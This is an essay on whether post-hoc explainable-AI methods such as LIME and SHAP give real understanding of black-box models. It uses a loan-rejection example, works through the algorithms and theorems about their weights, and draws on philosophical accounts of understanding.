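# Can explainable AI methods such as LIME give genuine understanding of black-box models?

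## Black boxes, explanation models and the question in dispute

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of complex machine-learning models intelligible to people. Many of its methods leave the complex model unchanged, fit a second, much simpler model to its behaviour, and take the explanation from the simpler one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is among the best known of these methods. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a person who reads such an explanation comes to understand the complex model or only feels that they do.

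Suppose a bank uses a neural network to assess loan applications. The network rejects one applicant, who asks why. Nobody at the bank can tell from the network itself, so the bank runs LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's outputs for similar applications. In the linear model, total debt has the largest weight against the applicant, so the bank replies that debt was the main factor. But LIME fitted the linear model after the decision, so that model had no part in it. Does the applicant now understand the rejection?

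The relevant kind of understanding is understanding-why, which means knowing why something is the case well enough to say what would have happened if things had been different. An applicant who has it knows what to change before applying again, or can see that the bank has made a mistake. Explanations also matter legally, because the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, has told lenders that the reasons they give for a rejection must describe the "factors actually considered or scored". That requirement is awkward for this bank, because it took its reason from a model that wasn't used to score the application.

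The applicant may also have a separate question, whether the rejection was fair. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls an answer to this question a normative explanation, which gives the moral reasons for treating somebody in a certain way. The two questions are connected, because a bank cannot justify a rejection by citing low income if income did not drive the decision.

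### Why a trained model is hard to follow

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs under labels, such as "approve" and "reject" for loan applications. A programmer who writes a rule by hand, such as rejecting anyone with debts above half their yearly income, can point to the line of code and give the bank's reason for it. To train a classifier instead, developers choose the general form of the model and supply past cases with known outcomes, here old loans that borrowers repaid or failed to repay. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes on those cases. Nobody picks the final numbers or has a reason for any particular one.

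Most of the argument about explanation models concerns deep neural networks, which are built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on if the sum exceeds a threshold: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ, where the x's are the signals, the w's the weights and θ the threshold. Developers stack the units in layers, so that the output of one layer becomes the input of the next, with at least two "hidden" layers between the input, such as an application form, and the output, such as a verdict. Some networks had hundreds of billions of connections by the time Fleisher wrote.

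Such a network is a black box, meaning its workings are hidden from the person concerned. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this opacity, each with a different remedy: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity.

Secrecy is the simplest reason a model is a black box. A company may keep its model a trade secret, as with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again after release. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model of three short rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts this equally well. So a model can be a black box because of a business decision, even when the task does not require a complex model, and publishing it would let others see how it works.

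Opacity that comes from a lack of expertise affects some people and not others. Even a regression takes a little background to read and can be misread, as Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). A loan applicant given the full equation of a simple scoring model might not understand it any better, while a statistician would follow it easily. Teaching and better presentation both help with this kind of opacity.

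A model can be opaque because of its complexity even when its code is public and the reader is an expert. LIME is meant to relieve this kind of opacity, which affects developers too. The developers of a neural network know how each unit works, how the units connect and which algorithm set the weights. They can print out every weight and still may have no idea why the network rejected a particular applicant.

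A single unit shows why the printout is of so little use. Suppose the unit receives the applicant's debt, in tens of thousands of dollars, with a weight of 1, and years in the current job with a weight of −1, and that its threshold is 2. For an applicant with $40,000 of debt and one year in the job, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, and the unit fires. For an applicant with the same debt and three years in the job, the sum is 1, and the unit would not fire even if the debt rose by another $5,000. The weight on debt is the same in both cases, so it does not determine by itself whether a little more debt affects the unit's output. That also depends on the other inputs, which in a deep network are mostly the outputs of thousands of similar units, far more than the seven or so things that people can keep in mind at once, by the estimate Rudin uses.

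The units also do not usually stand for anything a banker would recognize. A scoring formula has one number for debt and another for income, but in a network it is often unclear what a given unit or layer contributes, or which feature of the world it tracks. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls this problem link uncertainty. Fleisher adds that solving it would not be enough, because the features may turn out to be complicated mixtures that nobody has a word for.

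Two things are therefore obscure, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses Anders Søgaard's terms for them. Training opacity means that we cannot say how the training data led to these weights. Small changes to the data, even to the order in which the cases arrive, can alter the result. Inference opacity means that we cannot say why this input leads to that output. The loan applicant's question concerns inference, so a full history of how the network got its weights would not answer it.

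### Explaining the model or replacing it

The bank could avoid this complexity by replacing the black box with an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to understand directly. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes one for the task in the example. The model's designers had loan data with 23 features, each already meaningful to a person, and they judged that most algorithms would perform almost equally well on such data. So they built a two-layer additive risk model, which calculates its score by adding things up in two stages. When a bank using this model tells an applicant that debt counted against them, it is reporting a step in the calculation that produced the rejection.

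LIME belongs to the other response. It gives a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it explains a finished model without changing it. Babic and colleagues describe a second algorithm that learns from the black box's predictions rather than from the original data about who repaid. The black box normally still makes the decisions, because the second algorithm is less accurate.

The usual reason given for pairing a black box with an explanation model, instead of using one readable model, is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be, and the evidence in the paper supports Rudin for tables of meaningful features such as credit records or criminal histories. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. For images and genetic sequences, however,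 Babic and colleagues expect that a ban on black boxes would reduce accuracy, even though they criticise post-hoc explanation. Fleisher takes the same view of image recognition and translation. The bank in the loan example uses tabular data, so it could probably have done without a black box, but explanation models are needed most where black boxes are hardest to replace.

Post-hoc explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the black box over its whole range of inputs. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how the predicted risk changes with debt across all the applicants in the data. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the answer given to one applicant with a particular debt and salary. LIME is local, and so is SHAP, another widely used method, which divides a model's output among the input features by a rule from game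 theory. Global and local explanations of the same network can identify different features as important without either being wrong. Salary might matter most across all the bank's customers but hardly at all for a well-paid applicant with enormous debts. An explanation that debt was the main factor for one applicant therefore may not apply to another.

### Output agreement and faithfulness

The easiest way to assess an explanation model is to measure its output agreement, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the black box. If the bank tries both models on 1,000 applications and they give the same answer on 900, output agreement is 90 per cent. Faithfulness is how correctly the explanation describes what the black box does, including which features the black box uses. The literature does not distinguish the two in its terminology. Fleisher, for example, calls an explanation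 model perfectly faithful at the local level when it classifies all the nearby samples as the original model does, which is output agreement.

Rudin illustrates the difference with models that predict rearrest. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. In the US data that Rudin works with, however, age and criminal history correlate with race. Somebody could therefore fit an explanation model that uses race, find that its predictions match those of the black box fairly well, and wrongly report that the black box predicts an arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model containing race to the scores from COMPAS and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin can say only that it may well not depend on race beyond those correlations.

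The same thing could happen to the loan applicant. Suppose that the bank's customers with low incomes nearly always have large debts, and that the network uses income alone. An explanation model that uses debt alone would reject almost the same people. The applicant believes the letter, spends two years paying off the debt, applies again on the same salary and is rejected again. Debt was not a difference-maker, meaning a feature whose change would have changed the output. The risk of this error is greatest when the explanation model learns only from records of real customers, in which debt and income move together. A method that tests altered applications, as LIME does, might separate their effects.

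An explanation can also be about right even when the two models don't fully agree. If the network rejects people with debts above roughly $32,000 and the explanation model sets the limit at $30,000, they will disagree about everybody in between, but the applicant with $60,000 of debt still gets the correct reason. So 90 per cent agreement does not mean that 90 per cent of the explanations are correct. The true share could be lower or higher, and measuring it requires comparing the features the models use as well as their verdicts.

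### The two positions

Critics hold that post-hoc explanation models produce rationalizations, which are plausible accounts of a decision that do not identify what actually produced it. Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that such explanations cannot match the black box completely and are often misleading, so high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead. Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine in 2021, called the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works.

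The defenders reply that an account need not be wholly true to give understanding. Páez's 2019 paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, compares models that interpret a black box with subway maps, which are easier to use because their designers deliberately distort distances. Fleisher argued in 2022 that LIME's linear models resemble idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their objects by design but still help people understand them.

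Neither camp is uniform. Babic and colleagues allow that researchers may find rough approximations of a black box useful for generating hypotheses to test. Páez defends interpretative models in general but thinks LIME gives only functional understanding, which is a grasp of which inputs go with which outputs but not of how the model gets from one to the other. Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez to support their defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine, yet they count functional understanding, which he considers insufficient, among the benefits of those explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) restates the critics' case in strong terms, describing post-hoc explanations as approximations of a system's output by a mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". That goes too far for LIME, which fits its linear model to the black box's own outputs, although the fit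 does not guarantee anything about the computation behind them.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a question of principle with a question of practice. The question of principle is whether a model that works differently from the black box, and sometimes gives different answers, could ever provide genuine understanding of it. Rudin's claim that "Explanations must be wrong" is about principle. Rudin argues that an explanation model that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box superfluous, and this would be true however much the methods improved. The question of practice is whether LIME provides understanding as people use it now, on the models they use it on. Babic and colleagues are mostly making a claim about practice when they write that current algorithms are unlikely to deliver the promised benefits, "at least in health care".

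Fleisher argues only that explainable AI methods can give understanding in principle. He grants that LIME and SHAP may pick out different features as the most important for the same output, that some explanation methods can be deliberately manipulated, and that successful uses may be rare now. Someone could accept his whole argument and still not trust any particular LIME report. If he is right, the applicant's letter is not worthless merely because it came from a second model. Whether the applicant understands the rejection then depends on facts about this network and this linear model, above all on whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision.

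## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME makes altered copies of the applicant's application, usually thousands of them, and the network scores each one. LIME then fits its linear model to the copies and their scores. As *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method, the user has to make several choices, and some of them change the reason the applicant receives.

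### The algorithm

The user first chooses the features that the explanation may mention, which can differ from the black box's own inputs. For a text they are usually the words, and for a photo they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), so the input x becomes a row of ones, written x′. If the bank chooses high debt, short job history and late payment, an applicant with all three is x′ = (1, 1, 1). The user must also decide what "absent" means. For a superpixel it can mean a grey patch, and for high debt it might mean an ordinary amount of debt.

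LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the features chosen for the explanation, such as patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photo, so a list of patches can't explain the label, even if the rest of the method works well.

LIME then makes altered copies of the input by switching off features at random. The 2016 version randomly picks how many features to keep, then which ones. Each copy has a short form z′, such as (1, 0, 1), and a full form z that the network can process, here an application with high debt, a late payment and a long job history. The network scores every copy. Because LIME uses only these scores from the network, it works on any model. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a random forest (here 1,000 decision trees that vote on the output) took under three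 seconds on a laptop. For Inception, an image network, it took about ten minutes.

Copies that resemble the original count for more. Their weight comes from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the kernel width. If D² is the number of features switched off and σ is 1, a copy with one feature off has a weight of 0.37 and a copy with three off has a weight of 0.05. A larger σ gives distant copies more weight.

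Finally, LIME looks for the linear model that fits the weighted scores best while staying short enough to read:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box and f(z) is its score for a copy. G is the set of candidate linear models, g is one of them, and g(z′) is its score for the same copy. L is the sum of the squared differences between f(z) and g(z′) over all the copies, each multiplied by the copy's kernel weight. Ω limits complexity by being zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. The explanation, ξ(x), is the model in G with the lowest L + Ω.

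Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so LIME first runs Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes the weights of less useful features to exactly zero, and keeps K features. It then calculates the weights for those K by weighted least squares. The widely used software differs in places, for instance by adding a small penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero.

### Three features and two neighbourhoods

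Suppose the network's scores follow a rule that nobody at the bank knows. Every applicant starts at 0.1. High debt and a short job history together add 0.6, but either alone adds nothing. A late payment adds 0.2. The network rejects applications that score above 0.5, and the applicant, who has all three features, scores 0.9.

Three features allow only eight combinations, so LIME can test them all and chance plays no part. If all eight count equally, the best linear model is:

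g = −0.05 + 0.3 × (high debt) + 0.3 × (short job history) + 0.2 × (late payment)

Suppose instead that LIME uses only the applicant and the three copies with a single change. The best model is then:

g = −0.5 + 0.6 × (high debt) + 0.6 × (short job history) + 0.2 × (late payment)

| High debt | Short job history | Late payment | Network's score | Fit to all eight | Fit to four nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
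| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| yes | no | no | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| no | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| no | no | no | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

The fit to all eight combinations has perfect output agreement because it matches the network's decision every time. But every score is off by 0.15, and debt and job history appear to contribute 0.3 each, when they affect the score only together. A friend with the same debt but ten years in the same job might read the applicant's letter and conclude that debt adds 0.3 to the friend's own score, although it adds nothing.

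The applicant could also wrongly conclude that paying off the debt wouldn't secure the loan, because subtracting 0.3 for cleared debt from a score of 0.9 leaves 0.6, which is still a rejection. Paying it off would actually lower the score to 0.3, and the bank would grant the loan.

The fit to the four nearest cases gets this right, since 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. It matches the network exactly on six of the eight combinations. In the other two, debt and job history are both absent, and its scores are 0.6 too low and fall below zero. Someone who relied on it would expect a second improvement to help as much as the first, but the second has no effect.

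Both fits are arithmetically correct. Removing high debt lowers the score by 0.6 in half of the combinations and by nothing in the other half, so its average effect is 0.3, while its effect for this applicant is 0.6. The choice of neighbourhood therefore determines which effect LIME estimates. For an applicant who wants to know which single thing to change, the narrow neighbourhood is the right one here. Even then, removing a feature with a positive weight may not change the decision. Both fits correctly give late payment a weight of 0.2, but without the late payment the applicant would score 0.7 and still not get the loan.

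In practice, the kernel width σ determines the size of the neighbourhood. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) proved in *GLIME* that weighting evenly drawn copies with LIME's kernel has the same effect as keeping each feature with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and counting all copies equally. In the loan example, debt matters only in copies that keep the short job history, so its weight is 0.6 times the probability of keeping a feature. The weight is 0.59 for σ = 0.5, 0.44 for σ = 1 and 0.34 for σ = 2. The bank could print any of these weights without changing the network.

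An "and" rule is only mildly non-linear. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. If the network penalized applicants who had exactly one of high debt and short job history, the equally weighted fit would give both features a weight of zero, although the network used nothing else. As a safeguard, Ribeiro and colleagues propose measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the black box's scores that the linear model accounts for. R² would be 0 for the "exactly one" rule. It is 0.71 for the equally weighted fit in the table, which gives the user some warning even though output agreement is perfect. For the narrow fit it is 1, because the two combinations on which that model fails are not in its sample.

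### Theorems about the weights

LIME normally can't test every combination, so it estimates its weights from a random sample. Mathematicians have worked out what these estimates approach as the sample grows. Most of their results concern the version for tables, which by default divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. A feature counts as present in a copy if its value falls into the same bin as the original's.

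The simplest test is a black box that is itself linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that LIME's weight for each feature is then proportional to the model's slope, the change in its output per unit of that feature. They tried a model with ten features that computed 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored the other eight. LIME gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the rest about zero. It found the right features and signs, but the weights differ in size even though the model depends equally strongly on both features. This happens because the factor linking slope to weight depends on the width and on where the input lies in relation to its bin, so it differs between features. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's weight fell to zero, although the model still depended on it as much as on the first.

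That proof used a slightly modified LIME, which measures the actual distance between the original and each copy. The default version only counts the features whose bins differ. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and found that, for linear models, the weights depend on the bins but no longer on the width. The weight of a feature is its slope multiplied by the difference between its average value in the applicant's bin and its average across the other bins.

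This formula can give opposite reasons to two applicants with almost the same debt. Suppose that debts are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000 and that the score rises steadily with debt. With four bins, an applicant who owes $51,000 is in the third, where the average debt is $62,500, against $45,800 across the other bins, so debt counts against this applicant. An applicant who owes $49,000 is in the second bin, where the average is $37,500, against $54,200 elsewhere, so debt counts in this applicant's favour. Both reasons are true as comparisons with the other bins. With five bins, an applicant who owes $50,000 is in the middle one, where the average debt is the same as across the other bins, so debt drops out of the explanation however strongly it affects the score. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this cancellation in a ten-feature linear model, where going from four bins to five brought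 all the weights close to zero.

Switching off LIME's binning helps. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers a linear model's true coefficients in the limit, if the features are independent and normally distributed. The same paper notes that LIME's penalty on complexity can still remove features that have a real effect.

Garreau and von Luxburg also prove a more reassuring result. For practically any model, the weight LIME gives to a feature the model ignores tends to zero as the number of samples grows. In the earlier example, the network uses income alone while the bank blames debt. LIME varies each feature independently, so its samples do not preserve the link between debt and income among the bank's customers, and with enough samples debt's weight would vanish. But varying features independently also produces many applications that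 no real person would submit, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this disregard for dependence between features as a source of inconsistent explanations.

The width matters again for non-linear models. As it grows, a feature's weight approaches the black box's average score when the feature is in the applicant's bin minus its average score when it is not. In the loan example, the average is 0.5 with high debt and 0.2 without, which again gives a weight of 0.3. LIME's default width for tables is fairly large. At the value Garreau and von Luxburg give, a copy that differs from the applicant in every feature still counts about half as much as an exact match. LIME's local explanation may therefore be close to an average over all the combinations. Garreau and von Luxburg also trained a non-linear model on wine data and found that the same feature could count for or against the output, depending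 on the width.

The results for text and images are similar. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that, for a linear text model, a word's weight is roughly its coefficient in the model times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in this document and rare in others. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for image models that respond smoothly, each superpixel's weight resembles a sum of integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the model's slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. LIME's weights therefore carry information about the black box, and in simple cases we know exactly what information, though it is not always what a reader would take "debt: 0.3" to mean.

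### Variation between runs

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same application can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise, since the kernel gives distant copies little weight. For images, however, the kernel is the main cause of the instability. Its default width there, 0.25, is very narrow. Tan and colleagues calculate that in an image with 20 superpixels, a copy with one switched off has a weight of about one in ten million. A copy with half switched off, which is typical, has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all the copies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the small penalty that pulls the explanation's weights towards zero overwhelms the little information that remains.

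They tested this on 100 photos, explaining each one with ten different random seeds. At the default width, even with more than 2,000 copies, the lists of the 20 most important superpixels had an average overlap score of about 0.4, which means that two runs shared about 11 of the 20. R² was close to zero. Their alternative, GLIME, draws copies near the original instead of drawing them everywhere and discounting most of them, and it gave stable lists with 200 to 400 copies. They also prove that the number of copies sufficient for LIME grows exponentially faster than the number sufficient for GLIME. Because the theorems don't establish how many copies are necessary, the experiment is better evidence that LIME needs more.

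*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports less alarming results from ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held fixed. The rankings of the top ten superpixels had a concordance of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. This test is less strict than comparing lists, because it picks the ten superpixels by their average weight over all the runs and then measures only how closely the runs agree on their order.

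In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME on tabular data to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people from a US census dataset. Patel ran LIME five times per person, with 5,000 copies each time and binning switched off. The typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, and the three most important features usually stayed the same. SHAP's correlation was 0.997, and the weight it gave to age varied about a fifth as much between runs. But Patel's settings allowed SHAP about 60,000 model evaluations per explanation, far more than LIME had. On data like these, a bank that names only the top two or three factors would probably send the same letter after each run, but a bank that ranks ten factors might send different ones.

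Much of the current work tries to choose better copies. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to plan the set of copies instead of drawing them at random. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME and its stabilized successors for drawing copies from a fixed distribution, regardless of what earlier copies have revealed, and proposes picking informative ones instead. Neither approach settles how wide the neighbourhood should be. *Green LIME* points out that the width should be small where the model is strongly non-linear, and that choosing it well is hard or even impossible when the model's shape is unknown. To choose the width well, the user would already need to know part of what LIME is supposed to find out.

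### Errors that more samples do not remove

A stable explanation can still fit the black box badly. In Patel's experiment, LIME's median R² was 0.545, so the linear model typically accounted for just over half of the variation in the black box's scores near the person whose score was being explained. Turning binning back on raised the median R² to about 0.62.

LIME's linear model can give the wrong score even for the input it is meant to explain. In the loan example it gives 0.75 instead of 0.9, and more samples would not help, because the fit already uses every possible combination. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME generally makes some error of this kind, even when the black box is linear. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found such errors systematically when they compared LIME with their own methods, which consider only linear models that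 match the black box's output at the explained input. In one of their illustrations, a borrower pays 8 per cent interest because a low debt ratio takes off 3 points and a short credit history adds 11. These figures add up to the borrower's rate, which LIME's need not do.

Forcing the total to be exact can distort the weights, though. If we require the equally weighted fit in the loan example to give 0.9 for the applicant, the weights become 0.375, 0.375 and 0.275. This corrects the total but makes late payment, whose earlier weight of 0.2 was correct, look more important than it is.

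Curvature is another source of error that more sampling cannot remove. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any linear explanation of a model that curves at the input. The error is at least c·r²·‖H‖, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood, H describes the curvature and c is a positive constant. The error therefore never reaches zero, but the bound falls to a quarter when the radius halves, so the error may matter little for a smooth model and a small enough radius. With present/absent features, the radius cannot be made arbitrarily small, because the smallest possible change is to switch off one whole feature.

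### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also uses a linear model of present and absent features. It differs from LIME mainly in how it weights the combinations of features. The linear model's coefficients are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members. To find the Shapley value of debt, we start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and note how much the score changes when we add debt. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

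In the loan example, debt adds 0.6 if it is added after the short job history and nothing if it is added before. Each happens in half of the orders, so debt's share is 0.3. Job history also gets 0.3, and late payment gets 0.2. Together with the starting score of 0.1, these shares add up to the applicant's score of 0.9. In practice, SHAP usually fills in absent features with values from a set of background cases, and the starting score is then the average output for those cases.

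Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this form with three properties. The attributions must add up to the black box's output (local accuracy), a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's own procedure produces Shapley values if the penalty is zero and a different kernel replaces the exponential one:

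π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

M is the number of features, k is the number present in the copy, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, which forces the linear model to match the black box exactly in those two cases. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies closer to the original, while SHAP's is symmetrical and gives a copy with one feature present the same weight as a copy with one feature missing. When the black box is not linear, the two kernels can assign different importance to the same features, so LIME and SHAP may explain the same output differently.

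Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its kernel by rule of thumb. The uniqueness proof is an advantage for dividing a score into shares, but it does not guarantee that the shares predict what would happen if an input changed. If the applicant clears the debt, SHAP's linear model gives 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6, a rejection, whereas the network's score would be 0.3, an approval. LIME's equally weighted fit has the same three weights and gets the applicant's current score wrong, but it predicts this decision correctly.

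## What counts as understanding a model

In the loan example, SHAP gets the applicant's score right, while LIME correctly predicts the effect of clearing the debt. Which gives the applicant a better understanding of the rejection depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Kinds of understanding

Understanding-why concerns a single fact, such as why the network rejected a particular loan application. Objectual understanding concerns a whole subject or system, such as the US Civil War, the New York subway or the network itself. It involves grasping how the parts of that subject or system depend on one another. For the loan network, that would mean knowing roughly how it combines debt, income and job history for all sorts of applicants.

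Páez grants only that LIME gives functional understanding, which means knowing what a thing does without knowing how it does it. He takes the idea from the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, who use the example of an alarm clock. Its owner understands functionally why it beeps, because she set it to wake her. A mechanic could add that a circuit has closed between the buzzer and the power source. Páez applies the idea to machine learning, where functional understanding covers a model's purpose and how its decisions vary with its inputs. Like the clock's owner, someone reading a list of LIME weights does not know what happens inside. But the comparison is loose, because the owner knows what the beep is for, while the list does not include any purpose.

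An explanation of one prediction cannot give objectual understanding of the whole network. It can give functional understanding of one decision, but it is less clear whether it can also give understanding-why. Páez follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in treating understanding-why as objectual understanding on a small scale. For example, to understand why the earth is warming, a person must be able to say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a volcano the size of Krakatoa erupted. That requires some idea of how the atmosphere works. By the same reasoning, an applicant who wants to know what the network would do if their debt were smaller needs some idea of how the network works. For Páez, changing the inputs and watching the output is not enough, because it yields only generalizations from a few cases.

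This argument is weaker for a network than for the climate. Nobody can rerun the last century without people, but the bank can quickly rescore the application with an ordinary debt and observe the network's actual output. Páez is still right about untested cases. In the three-feature example, one test would show the applicant that an ordinary debt brings approval, but not that a longer job history would then make no difference. A local explanation can therefore give a modest degree of understanding-why, but further understanding requires some grasp of the rule that connects the two features.

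Páez also has a practical reason for wanting more than functional understanding. A model may rely on patterns that held in its training data but will not hold next year, and we can't tell from its past accuracy which patterns those are. He also cites an experiment by Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne which suggests that people generalize more readily from functional explanations. If that is true of LIME reports, readers will be tempted to apply the weight LIME gives one applicant's debt to all other applicants.

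### Knowledge, testimony and the feeling of understanding

Knowing a fact is not the same as understanding it, and this seems true even of facts about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives Bradford Skow's example of a person who knows that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid. Skow thinks this person does not understand why it turned red unless they also know how acid has that effect. Grimm objects that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding, because people chopping onions understand why their eyes are watering even if they know nothing about the chemistry.

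Both reactions make sense if understanding comes in degrees, which few philosophers deny. In Fleisher's example, a climate scientist explains to a layperson, in terms of temperature and drought, why wildfires have become more frequent. The layperson understands less than the scientist but still understands something. *Explicating objectual understanding* proposes three measures of how well a person understands: how well they can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified they are in relying on it. Somebody can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a confident loan officer may be very good at using a false theory of the network.

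The bank's letter is testimony, and understanding seems harder to pass on that way than knowledge. A stranger can tell us in one sentence that the next train arrives at 4:15, but students may not see how diabetes works even after a teacher explains it. Grimm points out that testimony sometimes conveys understanding just as quickly, as when a friend arrives late and says "traffic". But we already know how traffic delays people. An applicant who reads "debt" knows why debt worries a human lender, but not how this network treats it. The applicant will probably assume that the lender's reasons apply to the network, and the letter will then seem as clear as "traffic" did.

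That impression of clarity is not understanding either. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern theory of scientific explanation, distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy people completely. Henk de Regt later distinguished feeling that you understand something from actually understanding it, and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. People often think they know how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but the psychologist Frank Keil found that they are often badly wrong. The "ersatz understanding" that Babic and colleagues warn about is this feeling without actual understanding.

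### Whether understanding requires truth

Knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is factive too. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks so, although he requires only the central claims to be true and allows peripheral errors. Kareem Khalifa equates understanding with knowing a correct explanation. Michael Strevens also ties understanding to correct explanation, and he argues that false assumptions in scientific models are compatible with this because they highlight which factors truly make no difference. Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and de Regt hold that falsehoods can contribute to understanding in their own right.

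The best argument that understanding requires truth comes from simple cases of error. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. He does not understand why it burned down, however coherent his explanation is. Because of his false belief, he might put up cameras around the new house and hire the same electrician. If truth didn't matter, it would also be hard to explain why the phlogiston theory, which says that burning things give off a special substance, does not give us an understanding of fire.

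The best argument on the other side is that science gives us understanding even though it uses models, idealizations and distortions. Elgin (2023) uses this argument in *An Anatomy of Understanding* to conclude that objectual understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs. Páez makes a similar case for understanding-why. An engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, but it would be absurd to conclude that the engineer cannot understand why the bridge collapsed.

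These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Kvanvig can accept that understanding does not consist only of true beliefs, because he requires only the central ones to be true. The question is then which claims are central. Newton's theory is wrong about the nature of gravity, but an engineer who uses it to work out whether thicker cables would have held will get very nearly the right answer. Someone who believes the vandalism story will be wrong about whether new wiring would have saved the house. Both examples fit the view that claims about what depends on what must be at least roughly true, and that other claims need not be.

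De Regt's standard is looser. He requires that a theory be intelligible to the people who use it, and that the conclusions they draw from it be consistent and fit the evidence. What counts as intelligible changes over time. Seventeenth-century physicists found only pushes and collisions intelligible, but after Newton, eighteenth-century physicists accepted forces acting at a distance. This standard gives an uncomfortable result for the network that uses only income. If the explanation "debt" fits all the evidence the bank has collected, the bank would seem to understand the network's decisions.

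The requirement that claims about dependence be roughly true is strict, but a LIME report can meet it. The narrow fit in the three-feature example wrongly describes the network as a plain sum, but an applicant who uses it only for changes to one feature at a time doesn't rely on anything false.

### Two accounts of understanding

Fleisher offers a sufficient condition for understanding-why. A person understands why a fact holds if they accept an explanation of it and can exploit and manipulate the information in that explanation. The explanation must consist of information about causal patterns relevant to the fact.

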